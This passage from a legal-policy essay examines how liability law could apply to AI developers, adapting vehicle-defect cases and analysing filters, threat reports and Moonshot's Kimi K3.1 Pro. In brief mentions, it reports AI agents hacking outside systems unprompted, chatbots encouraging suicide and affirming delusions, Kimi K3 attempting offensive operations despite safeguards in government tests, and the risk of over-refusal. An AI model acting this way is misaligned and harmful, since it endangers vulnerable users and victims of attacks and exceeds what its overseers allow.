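Reporting laws can still help a claimant. Both states require developers to disclose their precautions against the misuse of highly dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack critical infrastructure. Like OpenAI's terms of use, a published plan for handling a particular misuse is evidence that the developer foresaw it. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), would combine the two approaches nationally. It would require transparency and reinforce the common law as a means of accountability, while setting a three-year "learning period" to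 avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules.

### Negligence or product liability

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks ordinary negligence should be the main basis for claims against model developers. It is already the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them.

He gives two examples to show why liability without fault would go too far. In one, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. In the other, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. He thinks almost no court would hold the developer liable in either case merely because its model had made the crime possible.

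He is mainly concerned about benefits that the developer is not paid for. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Good answers help many people, but the developer earns little from each one. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it might make the model refuse far too often. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay only if giving the information had been unjustified.

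Advocates of strict liability such as Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, reply that developers should pay for the harm and the government should subsidise the benefits. In principle, this gives developers the right incentives for both. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision about medicine doses, because refusing to answer would still lower the developer's liability without reducing its subsidy. The government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which seems hopeless to administer.

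Weil and others have also proposed limiting strict liability to unusually dangerous abilities, much as the institute's catastrophe bill would limit it to disasters. Ramakrishnan concedes that designing new pathogens would qualify, but he doubts that courts could draw the line in computer security. Finding a weakness in software can be the first step in attacking it or repairing it, and as more models learn to find weaknesses, releasing another one may help defenders more than attackers. His objection is less persuasive for pathogens, because a legislature could name that ability in the statute.

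Catherine Sharkey has argued for applying product liability to AI medical devices. In newer work, she and Kenneth Abraham propose different rules for different AI harms, with negligence for some. Product liability law eases the claimant's burden of proof. It also has a long record with ordinary goods, from car brakes to aspirin, as one supporter of the AI LEAD Act points out in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

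Ramakrishnan objects that product law normally requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it might not apply if thieves steal a model's weights, or if a company gives the weights away or uses a dangerous model only internally. He also worries that juries would focus on the finished product and its consumers, and pay too little attention to the developer's procedures or to bystanders. The first objection looks stronger than the second, since product law has protected bystanders for decades. A legislature can fix gaps in scope by statute, as the institute's bill partly does.

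The AI LEAD Act would make AI a product but still rely heavily on negligence, because two of its four grounds for liability require proof of a failure to take reasonable care. The choice between product liability and negligence may therefore matter less than it seems.

Another proposal is to treat a clear malfunction as evidence of a defect. A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself, or tells a psychotic man that his mother really is plotting against him, falls short of any sensible expectation of safety. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find the developer negligent on proof of the malfunction, injury and causation alone. The AI LEAD Act has a similar rule, but it lets a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred. Either version would save claimants a good deal of time and money.

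The consumer expectations test works well for a model that behaves badly towards its user, but not for deliberate misuse. A model that writes a convincing bank letter for a fraudster does what he expects. A court could look instead at what the public expects, and find that people are entitled to models that refuse to help criminals. It would then have to weigh risk and utility again to decide how much refusal is reasonable, because honest users would also be turned away.

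Ramakrishnan does not think any form of liability is enough. Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their own models, because their findings may later help a claimant. He therefore wants the government, or neutral experts it empowers, to check that developers are looking for risks and reducing them.

### The case for regulating use alone

Some people in the AI industry would exempt the models themselves from liability. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should attach to applications built to meet particular customer needs, not to the base models underneath. On this view, a fraudster should be liable, and perhaps whoever rented him a tool for fraud, but not the company that trained a general model.

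This makes sense because whoever gives a general model its purpose usually knows most about the risk, as did the hospital that used a hiring tool to rank nurses. The developer also cannot foresee every use, so an insurer would have trouble pricing the risk.

Courts have accepted this argument in product law before. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California declined to hold the manufacturer of a sound component liable for other companies' products, partly because it doubted that anyone could insure against such unknowable risks. Courts have also held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, and have generally refused to treat selling guns as an abnormally dangerous activity. Holding suppliers responsible for every choice their customers make would take little account of the customers' own responsibility.

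Liability for other people's crimes might also lead developers to stop publishing open models, because a developer cannot monitor how people use the weights or take them back once they are public. If that happened, outside researchers would lose the ability to study how the models work, smaller companies would depend more on a few large ones, and security teams would lose tools they use for defence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has described a general consensus that open security tools help defenders more than attackers.

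Critics of the Senate bill also fear it would hurt the whole AI industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability can drive useful products off the market, and Ramakrishnan thinks it has probably done so with some vaccines.

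But the person who knows most about a risk is not always the one who can prevent it. A user who knowingly commits fraud is very unlikely to stop himself, and he may be abroad, anonymous or unable to pay. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, suspend accounts and correct a weakness for every user at once. The developer of an open model can realistically prevent misuse only through what it does before release. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should never answer for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", although he accepts that courts may have to limit the duty carefully.

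The argument for regulating use alone is therefore convincing for ordinary skills such as writing emails, where no safeguard could stop criminals without also obstructing everyone else, but much less so for a rare and dangerous ability that the developer could have detected and restricted at modest cost. The component cases also support the argument less than its supporters need. The court in *O'Neil* protected the maker of a part that was not defective, which leaves open whether a model with weak safeguards is defective.

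Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). When Hawley announced his plans, he described liability for developers who design recklessly and users who deploy recklessly. Recklessness is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, so the bill would set a less demanding standard for developers than the AI LEAD Act, though it would also expose them to prosecution.

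The bill followed several disclosures by AI companies that their models had hacked into outside systems. A law governing how people use AI does little to address hacking that nobody told an agent to do. The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that hacking laws may not work well in these cases either, because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. He encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

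## The vehicle-defect test applied to a general-purpose model

A legislature that wanted a safety-defect law for language models could start from the test in *Wheels*. Under that test, a product is defective if a significant number of failures, in specified use or under ordinary abuse, create an unreasonable risk, though the maker can argue in defense that gross abuse caused them. Judge Leventhal wrote the test for a truck wheel, which has one job and breaks visibly, whereas a language model has thousands of jobs and often fails without anyone noticing.

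People also misuse models for very different reasons. A lawyer might ask a chatbot for precedents and file them in court without checking that they exist. This is *overreliance*, or trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies. A depressed teenager might come to depend on a chatbot he first used for homework, and a criminal might use it to defraud pensioners. The truck owners in *Wheels* and the drivers in the Autopilot and BlueCruise crashes were careless but, as far as anyone knows, did not want to hurt people, so their cases are much more useful for analyzing the lawyer's misuse than the criminal's.

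### Specified use

GM could state a truck's limit in pounds, but a model developer usually lists some forbidden activities and leaves everything else open. This makes the specified use very broad, which helps anyone trying to prove a defect. If a nurse asks a plain question about a dose and gets a dangerous answer, she has not misused the model, so the failure counts toward a defect without any argument about what the developer should have foreseen.

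Advertising can widen specified use further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes the company's newest model for uses including coding, 3D design and financial research. An analyst who relies on it for financial research is doing what Moonshot suggested. Small print telling the analyst to check every figure would probably do little to help Moonshot, just as the owner's manual did little to help GM.

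A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a rated load. GM could design for a 15% overload because the rated load was a definite weight, 6,000 pounds, but legal research has no comparable unit. The nearest substitute is probably a published error rate for each kind of task. A specification is easier to write for a finished product. A company that builds a legal research tool on a general-purpose model can say what the tool is for and test it for that use, so the vehicle-defect test fits the tool better than the underlying model.

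### What counts as a failure

A significant number of failures can be a tiny share of the total. Even the 1,503 failures that the government's statistician projected were less than 0.2% of the about 810,000 wheels GM had fitted. A regulator could likewise act on a small error rate in a model. Comparing failure rates across rival products, as Leventhal recommended, is easier for models than for cars because a tester can ask every model the same questions.

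Many model errors don't affect safety, such as giving the wrong release date for a film. The 1974 amendments to the Safety Act let the agency exempt a defect that is "inconsequential" to vehicle safety, and a law on models would need a similar exemption.

Failure is harder to define when the user means harm. A made-up precedent is a failure by any standard, but a model that writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster has done the task well. That is a failure only if we decide that a safeguard should have stopped it. NHTSA made a similar decision in the Autopilot recall when it counted crashes in which the system had performed as designed. However, a camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, whereas a dishonest request may look exactly like an honest one. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose members used ChatGPT partly to remove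 links from text, format data for worksheets and polish their work reports, all of which would look like office work if a safeguard examined each request separately.

The total number of failures is also hard to estimate. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. About 560 of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. These figures leave out accounts Anthropic didn't detect. Like carmakers' crash reports, they also tend to make the company that searches hardest for problems seem the worst.

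The presumption in *Wheels*, that failures happened in ordinary use, made up for missing evidence about how owners had loaded their trucks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may well have a record of the conversation, so it is fair to make that developer prove gross abuse. If people download a model and run it themselves, the developer has no such record, and under the presumption it would be responsible for failures it cannot investigate. That could be reasonable for a large company that chose to publish its model, but it would be harsher on a university laboratory.

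### Careless users

Overreliance on a model is almost exactly what Leventhal meant by ordinary abuse. One senator said at the hearings on the 1966 Act that "a human being is never going to be perfect", and that also applies to lawyers who rely too heavily on a model when they have a deadline.

A more accurate model can make the habit worse. Moonshot reports that the share of false claims on its own test of factual accuracy fell from 23.4% with its earlier model, Kimi K3, to 8.3% with K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The test used deliberately difficult questions, so everyday error rates should be lower. But suppose a lawyer's brief contains ten claims from the model, and each is independently as likely to be false as a claim on the test. The lawyer checks three claims and, if they are right, trusts the other seven.

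Suppose a lawyer checks three of the ten claims in a brief. All three would be right 45% of the time with the older model (0.766³) and 77% of the time with the newer one (0.917³), so a lawyer using the newer model would usually find nothing wrong. Yet 58% of the newer model's briefs would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.917¹⁰), compared with 93% of the older model's. The newer model is better, but its users get fewer reminders that it makes mistakes. NHTSA described a similar effect in drivers who had come to trust Autopilot.

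A legal research product could look up each citation in a database of real cases and flag any it can't find. The check is simple, and a maker that left it out would have trouble defending the design. The argument is weaker against the developer of a general model, because the same reasoning would call for separate checks for medicine, tax, engineering and everything else people ask about. A lawyer who files a fake citation without checking it is at fault either way. As in a vehicle recall, that would not excuse the maker if the lapse was foreseeable and the fix was cheap.

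### Vulnerable users

The *Wheels* test covers both specified use and foreseeable abuse. "Abuse" is a poor word for a depressed teenager confiding in a chatbot, but the label hardly matters under this test.

Leventhal's remark that a part could be defective in police cars but not in family cars is more useful here. A regulator could likewise find a model defective in a companion app for teenagers but not in a tool for programmers. The developer could also try to limit a recall to the app, as GM tried to limit its replacement offer to trucks with campers.

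This works only if someone can tell the groups apart. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, and the same general-purpose product also served adults at work. A developer can try to identify vulnerable users by checking ages and watching for signs of crisis, or it can make the whole product safe enough for them. Under the second approach, a novelist or a nurse who needed to write about suicide would probably run into more refusals.

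The *Wheels* presumption is also of limited help, because a presumption about how people used a product cannot establish whether the product failed. GM never denied that many wheels had broken, only disputed why. After a suicide, people know that someone died but not whether the model contributed. A regulator would have to look for a pattern across many conversations, as NHTSA did with crashes, and compare the model's behavior with that of a better-designed one.

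Judge Wright's reasoning in *Carburetors* would help the regulator at the next step, since even a few deaths would be enough once the regulator had shown that the design contributed to them. But that case involved a part that fell short of GM's own standards. It would closely resemble a case in which a chatbot broke its developer's own rules for handling a crisis. If the chatbot followed those rules but they were inadequate, the resemblance would be weaker, and the cost of better rules would be relevant.

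### Crimes committed with a model

Leventhal imagined a handful of owners loading their trucks to 12,000 pounds. If a handful means five out of roughly 300,000, that is about 17 per million. He excluded such loads because they were so far outside the expected range of use, regardless of the owners' motives. On that reading, a crime becomes ordinary abuse once enough people commit it, and chatbot-assisted fraud may well be common enough to qualify.

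That reading is hard to accept in full. Getaway drivers are foreseeable, but nobody would call a pickup defective because a bank robber drove off in it. Congress was thinking of careless owners who wanted their trucks to work. However, treating every crime as gross abuse would excuse a developer whose model readily helped a stranger make a biological weapon. Both users intend a crime, so motive alone does not separate the cases. They differ mainly because no sensible change to a pickup would stop the robber without spoiling the truck for everyone else, while a model can refuse to help with a weapon and remain almost as useful to its other users.

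Crimes by third parties have come up more often in tort law than in vehicle-safety law. A company can be liable for the harm from such a crime as an accomplice, or because its own carelessness or defective product contributed to it.

The US Supreme Court considered accomplice liability in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, but makes an exception for a maker that knowingly breaks a law on gun sales. Mexico relied on this exception, alleging that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. The court ruled 9–0 against Mexico on 5 June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

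Justice Kagan's opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces at length, says that an ordinary merchant does not answer for every criminal misuse of his goods, even if he knows that some customers will misuse them. He becomes an accomplice if he takes steps to promote the crime and "make it his own". She compared two earlier cases:

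- In *Direct Sales* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he was buying at least 300 times the normal amount of the drug. The pharmacy gave him discounts and pressed him to buy more, although the authorities had warned it about lawbreaking doctors. The court upheld its conviction.
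- In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack sued social media companies because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had "at most allegedly stood back and watched". That was not enough, even if they could have done more to prevent the crimes.

Most AI developers are much more like Twitter than the pharmacy. A developer that bans criminals when it finds them probably isn't taking part in their crimes. It might be if it knew that a customer was running a fraud and offered him a discount for heavier use.

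The comparison with guns is imperfect because a developer that hosts a model processes every request itself and may be able to notice when one account requests fifty fraudulent letters. Gun makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and the illegal sales happened only after that. A developer that publishes a model for download is about as remote from its users as the gun makers were.

The ruling also leaves the more important argument open. Mexico had complained that the makers did not use serial numbers that criminals couldn't remove. Kagan answered that failing to make this design change did not make them accomplices, but a jury in a product liability case would consider the safer design. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the court did not need to decide whether the makers had been negligent, because the gun statute does not let plaintiffs win on negligence alone. Even gun makers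 did not get complete protection, as the title of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* indicates. AI developers have no comparable federal statute.

A negligence claim against the developer faces the same causation problem as the suit over Suzanne Adams's death, because someone else committed the crime. Courts generally let such a claim proceed if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a landlord who leaves the street door unlocked may have to compensate a tenant whom an intruder attacks, because the lock was there to keep intruders out. A safeguard against fraud is similarly meant to prevent a crime by someone else. But the landlord already owed his tenants some protection, while a fraud victim may never have dealt with the developer, so a court could still decide that the developer owed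 her no duty.

A regulator modelled on NHTSA would not face most of this, because it would order repairs, not compensation. It could decide that a model needs a better safeguard without deciding who should pay for crimes already committed with it.

### Whether developers pay for looking

In 1969 Chevrolet's director of engineering told the government about its trucks, "We know and expect that some people overload it." AI developers now regularly publish similar statements about misuse of their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and *distillation*, the copying of a model's abilities into another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious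 uses of AI* (2026) notes that the company had been publishing threat reports for two years by February. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes, among other cases, a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia.

European law and some state laws also require developers to assess the severe risks of their most capable models. Given these assessments and the threat reports, a large developer could honestly call hardly any broad category of misuse unforeseeable. If foreseeable abuse counts as ordinary abuse, the gross-abuse defence is almost unavailable, and the case depends on whether the remaining risk is *unreasonable*.

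It would be perverse if companies that investigate misuse lost more lawsuits than those that do not. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. To reduce the legal risk, a company lawyer might well advise the safety team to write less down.

*Wheels* reduces the problem a little, because Leventhal judged foreseeability partly by experience with comparable vehicles and not only by what GM's staff had recorded. On the same approach, Anthropic's report on fraud also puts every other developer on notice. A rival that has never looked for fraud on its own service cannot claim ignorance, and it gains less by staying quiet.

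A company that does not look for misuse still benefits, because discovering a new kind of misuse would create evidence against the company before anyone else had any. Knowledge of the misuse can also support punitive damages, as it did in *Benavides*.

One way to limit the damage would be to let claimants use a threat report to prove that a misuse was foreseeable, but not that the model was defective. The developer will seldom be able to deny that the misuse was foreseeable anyway. Federal courts already have a similar rule for repairs. A plaintiff generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the original design was defective, because companies would then hesitate to make such improvements. A rule for threat reports should not protect a developer that finds a serious problem and does nothing. Tesla's record of George McGee's 23 strikeouts hurt the company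 because it had let him carry on.

The reports are less informative about reasonableness. Anthropic writes that its cases are notable and novel, not typical of misuse. Readers can't tell from these cases how often people misuse the model, how much harm results, or what a stronger safeguard would prevent.

### An invented example

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether a developer should have added a filter that refuses suspicious requests. All the figures are made up. For every million sessions, the regulator calculates the harm prevented by multiplying the number of misuses by the share the filter stops and by the average harm per misuse. It then calculates the value lost by multiplying the number of honest requests the filter wrongly refuses by $5, the value it assigns to each.

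| Invented case | Misuses per million sessions | Harm per misuse | Share stopped | Legitimate uses lost per million | Harm prevented | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, weak filter | 20 | $2,000 | 10% | 1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Fraud, better filter | 20 | $2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Fraud, better but blunter filter | 20 | $2,000 | 50% | 5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
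| Rare disaster, same blunt filter | 0.001 | $1 billion | 50% | 5,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |

The misuse in the top three rows is equally common and foreseeable, but only the better filter in the second row is worth having. Leaving it out would make the risk unreasonable. This conclusion assumes that an honest request is worth $5. If it were worth more than $20, the same filter would do more harm than good.

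In the last row, the misuse happens once in a billion sessions, far less often than Leventhal's overloaded truck, yet the case for the filter is the strongest of the four. Ignoring this misuse as gross abuse because it is rare would be a serious mistake. The filter would still break even if the disaster came once in 20 billion sessions. If it came once in a trillion, the filter would cost $25,000 and prevent $500 of harm. Nobody can measure a rate that low, so the regulator would have to rely on tests of what the model can do and on judgment about who might use it.

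The share of misuse that a model's refusals prevent is easy to overestimate. OpenAI observes that criminals usually combine AI with ordinary tools and sometimes use several models, so a criminal who is refused may just use another tool or model. The regulator should therefore count how many crimes the refusals prevent rather than how many requests the model refuses.

Honest uses are just as easy to overlook. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The figure comes from OpenAI's own signals, and the company has an interest in it. But if it is roughly right, a crude filter that refused any message resembling a scam could turn away more potential victims than fraudsters.

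The developer of a hosted model should have to produce the figures, since it holds most of them. California's *Barker* rule similarly makes the maker justify a design that has injured someone. A dollar total also leaves out who bears the loss. A pensioner who loses her savings is worse off than any of the hundreds of people who have to rephrase a question, and a regulator could reasonably give her loss more weight.

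### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published part of such a calculation. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it tried to reduce the model's ability to attack computers. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that this ability had grown steadily as training continued. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

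Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, on an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81.0%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. The removal therefore reduced the 57.2-point gain since K3 by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

This is useful evidence of a feasible alternative design. A claimant who argues that a developer should have left dangerous material out of training can now cite a company that did so in a model close to the best on coding tests. But Moonshot does not appear to have published the unfiltered version's scores on ordinary coding, so it is unknown how much the filtering hurt honest users. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review. Some of the material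 it removed would presumably have helped defenders too.

If a hospital sued a developer over an attack, the small size of the effect would make it hard to prove that filtering the training data would more likely than not have prevented it. On Moonshot's figures, the filtered model could still do about nine-tenths of what the unfiltered one could. A regulator considering a thousand such attacks might still require the filter, expecting it to prevent about a hundred. Neither number is reliable, because a benchmark is only a rough guide to real attacks, but a safeguard can be valuable to the public even when it does little to help one claimant's case.

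Whether K3.1 Pro is reasonably safe is a separate question, and 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot defends the score by comparing the model with others. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company does not want its open weights to exceed the strongest hacking ability that already exists. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, and that closed models that had been public for at least three months were even stronger.

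NHTSA accepted a similar comparison when it judged Tesla's brakes in 2017. But this comparison is too lenient as a rule for releasing models. If every developer may release a model as dangerous as the strongest one already available, the permitted level of danger rises with each new closed model, and no single release looks unreasonable.

The comparison with closed models also leaves out their safeguards. Anthropic writes that its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in their tests, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A regulator should compare what a criminal can get from each model, and by that measure a weaker open model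 could be more dangerous than a stronger closed one.

### Recalling a model

A recall has two parts, notice and repair. For a hosted model, the repair can be quicker and more complete than in any of the vehicle cases. Tesla needed about two years to install its Autopilot update in almost 99% of the recalled cars, whereas a developer can change the model on its own servers for every user at once. The developer can also suspend a single dangerous user or withdraw the model entirely. RTHK's *Moonshot hits AI mark with Kimi K3 launch* (2026) mentions that the US government abruptly withdrew Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

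Notice needs more attention, because a developer can fix a hosted model without telling anyone. A lawyer who relied on invented precedents last month needs to know that the model was producing them, so he can check what he has already filed. A developer that quietly adjusts its model and reminds users to check their work would repeat GM's mistake in its 1969 letters, which warned about overloading without admitting a defect.

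A repair can also cause new problems. A replacement wheel has one function, but a change that makes a model more cautious about medicines may make it less helpful to nurses or disrupt a product that another company has built on it. The regulator would need to test the repair afterwards, as NHTSA did with Autopilot.

None of these powers extends to a model that people have downloaded. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on the website Hugging Face in early November. The company can publish a safer version and ask Hugging Face to remove the old one, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

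Honest users of an open model may well install a better version, much as most vehicle owners respond to a recall when the maker pays for the repair. A lawyer, for example, would want a model that invents fewer cases. Vehicle recalls work because owners want the repair, or at least don't mind it. But a criminal who values the old model for its hacking ability has no reason to replace it, however easy the developer makes the switch, so the response rate among people who deliberately misuse the model would be close to zero.

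The decision about an open model therefore has to come before release, when evidence from actual use would be valuable. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps from 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, so it had less than two weeks to observe how people used the model and reconsider. A regulator could require a longer hosted period for models with dangerous abilities. Researchers and small companies would have to wait longer for the weights, and some forms of misuse would not appear until later, but the developer can fix a defect in every copy only before it releases the weights.
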